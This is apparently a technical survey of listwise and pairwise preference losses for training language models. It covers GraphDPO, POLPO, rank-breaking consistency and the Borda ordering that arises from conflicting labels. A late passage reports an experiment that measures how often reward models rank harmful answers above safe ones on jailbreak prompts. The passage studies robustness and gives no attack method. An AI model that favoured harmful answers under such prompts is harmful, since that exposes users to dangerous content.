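On a list of correct and incorrect answers, GraphDPO's first update has the same direction as the all-pairs loss's. With three correct answers, five incorrect ones and equal scores, GraphDPO gives each correct answer a push of +0.28 and each incorrect one −0.17. The all-pairs loss, averaged over pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, gives +0.17 and −0.10. The two losses diverge once the scores spread out, because GraphDPO concentrates more on the highest-scoring wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 0 and two wrong ones score 1 and −1, GraphDPO pushes the first wrong answer down 7.4 times as hard as the second, compared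 with 2.7 times under the all-pairs loss.

Liu and colleagues tested GraphDPO on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, and on programming problems from APPS. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters on eight fresh answers per prompt. The figures are accuracy in percent:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.9 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
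| DPO, one pair | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| List likelihood, ties in arbitrary order | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO's weighted pairs | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO with a verified solution added | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

GraphDPO scored 3.6 to 5.1 points higher than the list-likelihood baseline, well beyond the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues describe that baseline as GraphDPO without its handling of ties, so the gap is good evidence that forcing an order on tied answers hurts performance. Two older methods, MPO and SWEPO, which contrast whole groups of better and worse responses, reached 90.0% and 91.3% on GSM8K, but both did slightly worse than DPO on APPS.

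The comparison with DPO is weak evidence about which loss is better for a full list. The DPO baseline used only the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked of eight responses, so it had much less data per prompt. GraphDPO and the baseline may also differ in other ways. With only two answers per prompt, GraphDPO has the same loss as DPO, but it still solved 88.8% of GSM8K problems, more than the baseline. With four answers it reached 92.0%, close to its result with eight.

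The table has no test of equal-weight pairs with ties removed, and the closest baseline is LiPO. *Beyond Pairs* describes LiPO as requiring a strict order, but LiPO's published formula includes only pairs with different labels. If the baseline followed that formula, the mathematics results compare GraphDPO with a pairwise loss that also skips ties and weights the remaining pairs by the model's ranking.

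Most of these lists had only two levels of quality. Answers to mathematics problems were either right or wrong. On APPS, Liu and colleagues ranked programs by the share of tests they passed, but the starting model's samples had three or more levels on only 17.8% of prompts. GraphDPO's improvement over the starting model rose from 16.8 points on prompts with two levels to 36.2 on prompts with four or more. Liu and colleagues do not report this breakdown for the other losses, so the result does not show that GraphDPO handles several levels better than those losses do.

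### Answers that cannot be ranked

Ranking programs by the share of tests they pass can impose an order that the tests do not support. Suppose program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes only test 3, and program C passes only test 1. A is better than C because it passes everything C does and more. A also passes more tests than B, but B passes a test that A fails, so neither is clearly better.

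Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, compare two responses only when one Pareto-dominates the other, meaning that it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. Their method, POLPO, maximises the total Plackett–Luce probability of all complete rankings that agree with these comparisons. In the example, this total is the Bradley–Terry probability for A against C.

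With more comparisons, the joint probability differs from the product of the separate pair probabilities. If three responses have equal scores and two are better than the third, the probability that the worst one comes last is 1/3. Treating the two comparisons as independent gives 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, and so does GraphDPO. If one response is better than the other two, GraphDPO gives the correct 1/3, but separate pairs still give 1/4. For larger groups, POLPO computes the joint probability without listing every ranking, and in the coding experiments this added less than 0.1% to the training time.

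One of the baselines applies DPO with equal weight to every pair in which one response dominates the other. This is the all-pairs loss restricted to comparisons that the checks support, which *Beyond Pairs* did not test. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which a response passed every check. The first three columns are programming tasks, and the others are instruction-following tasks. For MathIF, the mathematical answer also had to be correct.

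| Loss | MBPP, 0.6 billion | MBPP, 4 billion | APPS | IFM5 | MulDimIF | MathIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 | 61.0 | 89.0 | 31.9 |
| GraphDPO | 41.3 | 65.9 | 21.8 | 59.6 | 89.7 | 24.8 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 61.3 | 90.1 | 33.8 |

Equal-weight pairs and GraphDPO each do better in three columns. Most of the differences are within the variation between runs, and the only large one, on MathIF, favours equal-weight pairs. When both losses leave out unsupported comparisons, there is no sign that GraphDPO's grouping gives a general advantage.

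POLPO scored highest on every test. On the two MBPP tests, it beat the better of the other losses by 1.7 to 3.5 points. On IFM5 and MulDimIF, its lead was within the variation between runs, and the APPS result comes from a single run.

Yamashita and colleagues also kept POLPO's likelihood fixed and changed only the rule for choosing which responses to compare. Ranking by the share of tests passed lowered the MBPP result from 44.7% to 42.0% for the smaller model and from 67.9% to 67.4% for the larger one, though the larger model's difference is too small to be reliable. The rule mattered more in a controlled task in which a small policy filled in three branches of a program, which was then tested on 60 inputs. In one hard version of the task, the policy reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program in all five runs with Pareto comparisons, but in only three with ranking by the share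 of tests passed. It never reached that level when fully correct programs were compared only with all others, because at first there were no correct programs to compare.

Leaving pairs out can discard useful comparisons. If each program in a group passes a test that all the others fail, no program dominates another and the group provides no training signal. Ranking by pass rate could still favour a program that passes nine tests over one that passes a single different test, which is often reasonable.

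A similar problem arises when a recommender system is trained on one set of items that a user liked and another that the user did not like. With three liked items and five others, 720 complete rankings place every liked item above the rest. As Yamashita and colleagues describe it, Mult-DPO (2026) avoids summing over such rankings by minimising a simpler upper bound on the exact loss.

### How far the experiments agree

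Equal-weight pairs and the list likelihood perform almost equally well on complete rankings. In LiPO's main tests, equal-weight pairs led by up to 1.6 points. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, they led by 0.4 points with Qwen2 and trailed by 1.1 with Mistral. These differences are too small to decide between the two losses, so the choice can rest on practical differences. The all-pairs loss handles ties unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the list likelihood can cause numerical errors in 16-bit training because it isn't divided by the length of the list.

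Weighted pairs have broader support. They did better than equal-weight pairs in LiPO's tests and with Mistral, and better than the list likelihood in *Beyond Pairs*, whose team had no stake in the method. However, the gains were usually one to three points, and with Qwen2 the average rose by only 0.2. Errors in the labels also make the weights less reliable. In most of these tests, the model that supplied the labels also judged the results, which favours a loss that follows that model closely, including its mistakes.

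Each of the four papers ranks its own method first, partly because a method's developers know best how to tune it. The result can change when another team runs the test. In *Beyond Pairs*, GraphDPO solved 72.9% of APPS problems, compared with 68.7% for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards each answer relative to the others in its group. When Yamashita and colleagues tested both on easier APPS problems with a different model, GRPO solved 23.6% and GraphDPO solved 21.8%.

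The policies are also small, with at most 11 billion parameters, and most results on chat and summaries come from models released in 2023 or earlier. Larger models may not show advantages of the same size, especially since most of the advantage of weighting pairs disappeared in human evaluations when the T5 policy was larger.

For a new project, equal-weight pairs without ties are a reasonable starting point. If the quality labels are reliable and the top of the list matters most, weighting is worth trying, since it needs no extra forward passes. When computation is scarce, four responses per prompt may be enough, as both GraphDPO on GSM8K and the all-pairs loss with Qwen2 showed most of their improvement by that point. β needs tuning again whenever the selection of pairs changes. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with Mistral, adding 27 pairs improved the score by either 19 points or less than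 one, depending on β.

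## Whether pairs taken from a ranking recover the true scores

The experiments so far tested a loss by the models it produced, but a loss can also be tested in theory. Suppose each response has a true score, and labellers' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model with those scores. A loss is statistically consistent if minimising it recovers the true scores as the data grow. Rank breaking means splitting rankings into pairs and treating the pairs as independent. Whether it is consistent depends on which pairs are kept.

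### Why the all-pairs loss is not a true likelihood

For the same three responses A, B and C, with strengths 4, 2 and 1, the table compares the Plackett–Luce probability of each ranking with the product of its three Bradley–Terry probabilities, which the all-pairs logistic loss uses instead. The calculations with these strengths are illustrations based on the formulas, not published results.

| Ranking | Plackett–Luce probability | Product of pair probabilities |
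|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40/105 = 0.381 | 0.356 |
| A, C, B | 20/105 = 0.190 | 0.178 |
| B, A, C | 24/105 = 0.229 | 0.178 |
| B, C, A | 6/105 = 0.057 | 0.044 |
| C, A, B | 10/105 = 0.095 | 0.044 |
| C, B, A | 5/105 = 0.048 | 0.022 |
| Total | 1 | 0.822 |

The products add up to less than 1 because independent pairs can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking can produce a cycle, and the two possible cycles account for the missing 0.178. The all-pairs loss is therefore not the negative log-probability of the ranking. Statisticians call the product of the pair probabilities a quasi-likelihood or composite likelihood.

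The true scores can still minimise the expected loss when the pairs depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when its terms are dependent. Each pair taken alone follows Bradley–Terry, so its expected loss is lowest when the gap between the two predicted scores equals the true difference. The true scores satisfy this condition for every pair at once, so they also minimise the expected total. Dependence between pairs affects how much the estimate varies from one dataset to another, but not the value it approaches.

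Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove this and explain it another way. The scores that minimise the all-pairs loss make each item's expected rank equal its average observed rank. In the example, the average ranks are 1.53 for A, 2 for B and 2.47 for C, and only strengths in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 reproduce all three. Han and Xu also show that the largest error in any item's score goes to zero as the number of items grows, provided that scores are bounded, lists are of limited length, and rankings overlap enough to connect the items.

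### Which pairs keep the right proportions

This example uses 105 hypothetical rankings, with each possible ordering appearing exactly as often as the model predicts. Each method below keeps different pairs from these rankings, and the table shows the counts of comparisons between A and B. The true probability that A beats B is 0.667.

| Pairs kept | A beats B | B beats A | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
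| All pairs | 70 | 35 | 0.667 |
| Best against the rest | 60 | 30 | 0.667 |
| Adjacent pairs | 50 | 29 | 0.633 |
| Best against worst | 20 | 6 | 0.769 |

Adjacent pairs understate A's advantage because a win by B is more likely to enter the data than a win by A. When A comes first, B follows directly two times out of three, but when B comes first, A follows directly four times out of five, since A is stronger than C. Keeping only the best and worst responses overstates A's advantage, because a strong response like A rarely comes last. More data would not correct either error.

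A model fits all three scores together, so its final estimates can differ slightly from the shares. For adjacent pairs, the joint fit gives A a probability of 0.624 against B. In the other three rows, the estimate equals the share.

Both biased methods put A, B and C in the right order, but they get the distances wrong. Best against worst gives strengths in the ratio 8 : 2.4 : 1 instead of 4 : 2 : 1. This matters for a policy trained with DPO because its probabilities depend on the score gap divided by β. With β = 0.1, the true scores multiply the odds of A over C by 4¹⁰ relative to the reference model, whereas the biased scores multiply them by 8¹⁰, about a thousand times more. A larger β could reduce the overall exaggeration but not correct all the distances, because the bias widens the gap between A and B more than the gap between B and C.

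Azari Soufiani and colleagues worked out in 2013 and 2014 which sets of pairs are consistent. As Khetan and Oh describe the rule in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), a method that compares the response at a given position with any lower-ranked response must compare it with all lower-ranked responses. Comparing all pairs satisfies this rule, as does comparing the best response with each of the others. With three or more responses, comparing only adjacent pairs or only the best with the worst violates it.

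A Plackett–Luce ranking is drawn one response at a time, and A is drawn before B with probability a/(a+b), where a and b are their strengths, whatever other responses remain. Comparing each drawn response with all those left includes every pair, so A beats B in the correct share of rankings. If a method keeps the pair only when the second of the two is drawn immediately after the first, or only when it is drawn last, the selection depends on the strengths and distorts that share.

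Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, prove that the same condition is necessary and sufficient when the method fits scores by multiplying pair probabilities, as the all-pairs logistic loss does. They also determine which weights still allow the true scores to be recovered. A pair's weight may depend on the position of its higher-ranked response, so a loss can emphasise the top of the list, but it may not depend on the distance between the two positions. If pairs two places apart counted double in the example, A's share against B would be 0.687.

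A weight may also depend on which two responses are in the pair, as long as it is the same whichever response wins and the weighted pairs connect all the responses. The rank factor in LiPO's weights meets the first condition if developers treat it as fixed, because it comes from the model's ranking rather than the labellers'. The quality factor comes from the labels, so the result does not cover the full weight.

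Equal weights on all pairs also suit ranking models other than Plackett–Luce. Plackett–Luce is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and sorting the results, and other noise distributions give other ranking models. For Gaussian noise, Zhao and Xia prove that equal weights are the only consistent way to weight pairs by their positions in the ranking, so pairing only the best response with each of the others no longer works. Equal weighting uses every pair from every ranking without selecting among them, so each response beats each other response in its true proportion under any model. The penalty must still match the noise. For Gaussian noise, this means replacing σ with the pair probability that the Gaussian model implies.

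### Partial rankings and ties

Including all pairs is safe only if the ranking is complete. Suppose labellers mark only the worst of the three responses. If they mark B, we know that A and C both beat B, but not how A and C compare. In the 105 rankings, B comes last 30 times and A 11 times. The labels therefore give 41 comparisons between A and B, and A wins 30 of them, a share of 0.732 instead of 0.667. Again, whether the data include a comparison depends on how the responses were ranked.

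Khetan and Oh avoid this bias by using only separators. A separator is an item that the label places above or below every other item, with at least one item below it. The method compares each separator with everything below it and ignores all other pairs. In one of their examples, with six items, the label gives 13 comparisons. The separators are the items in first and fifth place, so the method keeps only their six comparisons with lower items.

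All comparisons from one separator must have the same weight, but different separators can have different weights. Khetan and Oh divide each separator's weight by the number of items below it. Without this division, the top item in a list of 128 would have 127 times the total weight of the second-last item, although each position reflects one choice from the items that remain. They prove that, with these weights, the typical error per item is at most proportional to √(d log d / S), where d is the number of items and S is the total number of separators. The constant grows quickly with the range of the scores and depends on how well the rankings connect the items.

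They tested the weights on simulated lists of 128 items, drawn from 1,024, in which only the top places were in order. Every comparison in such a partial ranking involves a separator, so equal weights are also consistent here. The adjusted weights were more accurate than equal weights, and as accurate as using the full likelihood.

In another simulation, with eight separators at random positions, Khetan and Oh gave a second method the same number of pairs, chosen at random from those that the labels revealed. This method was inconsistent, and its error stopped falling as the data grew. On small datasets, however, an inconsistent method can have the smaller error because its estimates vary less, so consistency is a poor guide there.

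A list of correct and incorrect answers has no separators if two or more answers are correct, since the correct ones are tied with each other. By this theory, no set of pairs from such a list is guaranteed to recover the true scores. But the theory assumes that a hidden random ranking exists and that the label reveals fixed parts of it. A program that checks answers does not produce labels this way, and the number of correct answers varies from list to list, a case that Khetan and Oh leave to future work. The result is therefore not an argument against skipping ties in mathematics or programming, but scores learned from such pairs need not be Plackett–Luce scores. When the assumptions hold, using the total probability of all complete rankings that agree with the label, as POLPO does, avoids the bias without discarding comparisons.

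### How much precision the pairs lose

The list likelihood uses the exact probability of the ranking, so with enough data it gives the most precise estimates. The simplest case to calculate is a list of K responses whose true scores are all equal. The all-pairs loss then needs

4(K + 1)(K − H) / (3K(K − 1)), with H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K,

times as many rankings for the same precision. This factor is 1 for pairs and approaches 4/3 for very long lists. The same calculation for other losses gives:

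| Loss | Rankings needed, K = 4 | Rankings needed, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List likelihood | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs with Khetan and Oh's weights | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| All pairs, equal weights | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| Best against the rest | 2.6 | 6.9 |

Comparing only the best response with the rest is consistent but discards information, because it ignores the order of the responses below the first. The adjusted weights do well because they nearly reproduce the list likelihood. When scores are equal, giving a weight of 2/(K − k + 1) to each comparison between the response at position k and one ranked below it produces the same gradient as the list likelihood. Khetan and Oh's weight of 1/(K − k) is almost proportional to this weight except near the bottom of the list.

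Han and Xu's simulations agree with these figures. With 200 items and about 5,800 rankings of three to six items, the standard deviation of a score was 0.124 for the list likelihood and 0.131 for the all-pairs loss. Precision improves with the square root of the amount of data, so the all-pairs loss would need about 12% more rankings to match the list likelihood. For a method that used only the top item of each ranking, the standard deviation was 0.220, and it would need about three times as many rankings. The true scores differed by at most 1, so the simulations don't show how much precision the pairs lose when some items are far better than others.

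Han and Xu recommend the all-pairs loss because its standard errors were much faster to calculate, taking 0.9 seconds instead of 48 in one example. This advantage does not extend to training a reward model, where the forward passes account for most of the computation with either loss.

### Reward models and the policies trained on them

In these studies, the same items appear in many rankings, whereas a response in preference data usually appears in only one. Zhao and Xia prove that the scores stay finite only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. In a single ranking without ties, no chain leads from a lower response to a higher one, so training would push the gaps between scores towards infinity if each response had its own free score. A reward model can learn finite scores only because it uses the same parameters to score responses to different prompts.

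Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a simple model of this kind. They describe each prompt and response by d known features and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Training has to find the weights from n ranked lists that follow Plackett–Luce. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and true gaps over all pairs in the data. If the data determine the weights, the error of the all-pairs loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

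C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where C is a constant. Four times as many lists therefore halve the bound. The factor γ is the slope of σ at the largest gap that the assumptions allow. If that gap is 6 instead of 2, γ falls from 0.105 to 0.0025 and the bound becomes about 43 times as large. Large gaps are hard to estimate because the better response wins almost every time.

The corresponding bound for the list likelihood has K⁴ inside the square root and a smaller γ, which makes the list likelihood look worse. Zhu and colleagues think their proof is probably too loose for this loss. They also derive the variance of both estimates for large datasets, where the list likelihood is more precise. In simulations with three features and up to 500 lists, both errors shrank as the data grew. The list likelihood had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine responses than with four.

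Accurate reward gaps on the training pairs do not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. The error measure gives little weight to responses that rarely appear in the data, so their estimated rewards can remain very inaccurate. The policy is then likely to pick a response whose reward is overestimated.

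They address this by judging each policy by the lowest reward still plausible given the data, which penalises responses with little evidence. In the same case, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The general guarantee requires the data to cover the responses the best policy would choose. Zhu and colleagues see the Kullback–Leibler penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback as an approximation to this method, because it keeps the policy close to responses like those in the data. Switching from pairs to the list likelihood would not solve the problem, since the two losses are identical for lists of two.

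### Neural networks and deterministic rankings

Part of this theory holds for neural networks as well as linear models. The true scores minimise the expected all-pairs loss if the rankings follow Plackett–Luce and the network can represent those scores up to a constant for each prompt. If the network cannot represent them, even the consistent losses can lead to different scores, because each balances the fit across pairs differently. The next section covers preferences that do not follow Plackett–Luce.

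The guarantees about error are harder to apply in practice. Zhu and colleagues keep the features fixed and train only the final layer, but developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features. Gradient descent may also stop before it minimises the loss. The 6% and 14% losses of precision therefore only suggest that the choice between pairs and the list likelihood matters little for short lists, which agrees with the small differences in the experiments described earlier.

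Many recent datasets do not meet the first requirement, because a reward model ranked the responses. A deterministic reward model that scores A above B will do so every time. Under Bradley–Terry, a win rate of 100% requires an infinite score gap, so there are no finite true scores for the loss to recover. The data still contain the order, which adjacent pairs are enough to determine, and without randomness there are no selection effects to distort the win rates. Statistical consistency is therefore no reason to prefer all pairs to adjacent ones, and the choice has to depend on how well each loss trains in practice.

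Developers who have the reward model's scores could restore the randomness by adding independent Gumbel noise to each score before sorting. The resulting rankings would follow Plackett–Luce exactly, with the reward model's scores as the true scores, and the results above would apply. Training would then recover the reward model's scores, including their errors.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, tested whether comparisons derived from people's numerical ratings have the same distribution as comparisons that people make directly, and found a statistically significant difference. Training on the two kinds of data can therefore produce different scores, even with a consistent loss, and more data of either kind would not remove the difference.

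## What the loss learns when preferences conflict

The guarantees in the previous section assume that all labels come from one set of true scores plus random noise. But labellers can also disagree because they want different things, in which case there are no true scores to recover and training has to settle the disagreement.

### Cycles

Suppose three equal-sized groups of labellers rank the responses A, B and C. The first group ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two thirds of the labellers then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each labeller is consistent, but the majorities form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle. No scores can match all three majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

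The logistic all-pairs loss gives the three responses equal scores. The gaps s_A − s_B, s_B − s_C and s_C − s_A always add up to zero, and the expected penalty for each is the same strictly convex function of the gap. The total penalty is therefore smallest when the gaps are equal, which means each is zero. The model then predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although the true rate is 67%. The hinge loss with margin m reaches its minimum expected value whenever the scores differ by at most m, so the final order can be arbitrary.

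Cycles can also arise by chance. If three labellers each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with random rankings from at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so a cycle becomes almost certain as n grows. A similar bound holds when some responses are stronger than others. These probabilities come from assumed models of voting. Measuring the actual rate in human or model judgements requires several judgements of each pair, which most preference datasets lack.

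### Why the loss orders responses by Borda score

A response's Borda score is its average probability of beating the other responses in the list. When every pair appears equally often, the logistic all-pairs loss orders responses by this score. To prove it, let p_ij be the share of labellers who prefer response i to response j. Up to a constant factor, the expected loss is

Σ [p_ij · log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))) + p_ji · log(1 + exp(s_i − s_j))], summed over all pairs.

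At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

Σ σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ p_ij, with both sums over all j other than i.

The right-hand side is response i's Borda total, or K−1 times its Borda score. Adding σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides extends the left-hand sum to all K responses:

f(s_i) = Borda total of i + 1/2, where f(t) = Σ σ(t − s_j) over all j.

The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so a higher Borda total means a higher score.

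Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for reward models trained on conflicting labels. The result is much older in other fields. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation for the minimum back to Zermelo, whose work preceded Bradley and Terry's. This equation is also equivalent to the rule Han and Xu describe, in which expected ranks must match average observed ranks.

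The proof assumes that each response can have any score and that the loss reaches its minimum at finite scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee the second condition by adding a small penalty on squared scores, which leaves the Borda order unchanged.

The Borda order can differ from the order that majorities prefer, even without a cycle. Suppose 55% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. Solving the equations for the minimum gives scores of 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C:

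| Pair | Raters who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A majority of raters prefer A to each rival, but A's Borda total is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, compared with 0.45 + 1 = 1.45 for B and 0.45 for C. The loss therefore ranks the responses B, A, C. This order has a higher expected pairwise error, which is the average number of pairs on which an order contradicts a rater, than the order A, B, C. The order A, B, C contradicts 45% of raters on two pairs and the rest on none, for an average of 0.90. The order B, A, C contradicts every rater on one pair, for an average of 1.00.

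Minimising the DPO loss with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of B over A by exp(5.3), or about 200, relative to the reference model, even though most raters prefer A.

### The case for putting B first

B is a reasonable choice if the aim is to satisfy raters on average. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. B's average rank is 1.55, and A's is 1.90. If each step down a ranking lowers a rater's satisfaction by the same amount, the response with the highest Borda score gives the highest average satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over support from a narrow majority. They also give the usual criticism that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

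Rankings do not record how strongly people prefer one response to another. If A were worth 10 to its supporters and every other response were worth at most 2 to anyone, A would have the highest average value. Majority voting would choose A here, but it ignores strength of preference too, so it can also choose A when another response has a higher average value.

A more serious weakness is that the Borda order depends on which other responses are in the list. In the example, every rater places C directly below B, as might happen if C were a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Without C, A beats B by 55% to 45% and the loss puts A first. Adding C gives B a unanimous win and moves it to first place, although no rater has changed their preference between A and B.

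This is a practical problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers can merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to detect. They describe a requirement from Procaccia and colleagues (2025) that an added near-copy should receive almost the same reward as the original and barely change the other rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) report in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss can meet this requirement.

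Borda scoring also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If A's supporters report A, C, B instead of their true ranking of A, B, C, A moves to the top, with Borda totals of 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B.

### Fisher consistency

Gradient descent cannot minimise pairwise error directly, so the logistic and hinge losses serve as substitutes. A substitute is Fisher-consistent if minimising its expected value also minimises the expected error, whatever the distribution of labels. Statistical consistency, by contrast, requires the labels to follow an assumed model. The 55/45 example shows that the logistic all-pairs loss is not Fisher-consistent for pairwise error, since minimising it gives an error of 1.00 when 0.90 is possible.

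Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, show that the problem extends far beyond this loss. In their setting, each judgement is a set of weighted preferences between items, with no cycles, and the error is the total weight of the preferences that the scores contradict. They prove that finding the scores with the lowest expected error is NP-hard. Computers can minimise most convex losses efficiently, so these losses cannot be Fisher-consistent in general unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

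Convex losses might still work when the best order is easy to find, so Duchi and colleagues also studied a low-noise case. They define the net preference for i over j as the average weight for i over j minus the average weight for j over i. The low-noise condition rules out cycles by requiring that, whenever the net preferences for i over j and for j over k are both positive, the net preference for i over k is at least their sum.

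Even under this condition, they prove that losses of the following form are not Fisher-consistent:

Σ h(Y_ij) · ℓ(s_i − s_j), summed over all ordered pairs,

where ℓ is convex, Y_ij is the weight of the preference for i over j, and h is a function with h(0) = 0. The logistic and hinge all-pairs losses both have this form. A second theorem gives the same result for convex losses that use the weight to set a margin.

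The 55/45 example does not meet the low-noise condition. Its net preferences are 0.10 for A over B, 1.00 for B over C and 0.10 for A over C. They contain no cycle, but the condition requires the net preference for A over C to be at least 1.10.

When rankings are complete and pairs are weighted equally, the logistic loss cannot fail under the low-noise condition. If a majority prefers i to j, the condition ensures that i's net preference over each other response is at least as large as j's. Response i then has the higher Borda score, so the Borda and majority orders agree.

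A low-noise failure requires incomplete or unequally weighted comparisons, as in this constructed example:

| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the first response | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B and C | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| A and C | 100 | 60 | 20 |

The condition holds because 20 is more than 10 + 1, and the order A, B, C has the lowest error. But the logistic loss gives scores of 0.50 for A, 0 for C and −0.69 for B. It puts C above B because B lost every comparison with A, while C won 40 of its 100 comparisons with A.

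### Averaging the judgements first

Duchi and colleagues recover consistency by averaging all judgements for a query before computing the loss. Each pair then contributes a penalty in one direction only, weighted by its net preference:

Σ (net preference for i over j) · ℓ(s_i − s_j), summed over pairs in which this preference is positive.

This loss is Fisher-consistent for pairwise error, even without the low-noise condition, if the net preferences contain no cycle and ℓ is convex, never increases with the gap, and has a negative slope at zero. The 55/45 example with the logistic penalty meets these requirements, and the loss approaches its minimum only as the scores spread apart in the order A, B, C.

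The guarantee applies at the minimum of the loss, and the ranking can differ early in training. When all three scores are equal, this loss pushes A by +0.10, B by +0.45 and C by −0.55, because the preference for B over C is much stronger than the others. B therefore leads at first, and stopping training early can leave it ranked first.

A simpler approach is to replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers do this before fitting a reward model. The loss then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two, B one and C none, which gives the order A, B, C. However, a 55% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. Like averaging, this approach requires several judgements of the same responses.

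If the labels give every item a relevance score, consistent convex losses also exist for normalised DCG, which is DCG divided by its highest possible value. Duchi and colleagues prove that a loss is consistent for this measure exactly when minimising the loss sorts items by their expected normalised gain. They suggest several ways to build the relevance scores from pairwise labels, including the Borda count. Whether a Borda order is an error or the intended result therefore depends on the measure.

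Pairs are sometimes unnecessary. Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier (2012), in *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization*, consider labels that mark each item as relevant or irrelevant. Earlier work had found the usual pairwise losses inconsistent here. They prove that a logistic loss on each item separately is consistent, because

P(i relevant, j not) − P(j relevant, i not) = P(i relevant) − P(j relevant).

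The best order therefore depends only on each item's own probability of being relevant, or on a weighted version of it if some judgements count more than others. This could suit a reward model trained on conflicting verdicts of "good" or "bad". It fits DPO less naturally, because DPO's unknown constant β log Z(x) cancels only in the difference between two responses.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not in the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, the instructions they followed, or a passing error of judgement. The reward model has to give each response a single score, so it combines all these contexts by the Borda rule.

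One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to each of the 20% who need it and −1 to each of the others. Its average value is +1.2, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that include it.

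Extreme opinions count for less under the Borda rule because it replaces a response's value in each context with its percentile among all responses, then averages these percentiles. An answer that is vital to someone can therefore get no higher a score from that person than it would if it were merely their favourite. This limits the influence of people with extreme views, but also of people with urgent needs.

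If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to each response's value, the learned order still matches the order of average values under mild conditions. Uniform and Gaussian noise both meet these conditions. In general, however, no method can recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

To test these effects, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which labellers had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on the two combined. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into answering a harmful request. They also measured helpfulness accuracy, the share of ordinary test pairs on which the model agreed with the labellers.

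They also trained a model that gives each response a probability distribution over scores. The spread of this distribution should show where hidden context matters. Scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution penalises responses that do well under one set of instructions but badly under the other.

| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
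| One score, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both, ordinary use | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both, bottom 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution of scores reduced the problem only when answers were compared by the low end of that distribution. In ordinary use, the distributional model favoured harmful answers more often than the model that predicts single scores. The experiment tests reward models, not policies trained on them. It also doesn't show that the Borda rule caused the 25.1% result, since any method that merges two conflicting sets of instructions has to compromise between them.

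### Rewards that cannot fit every order

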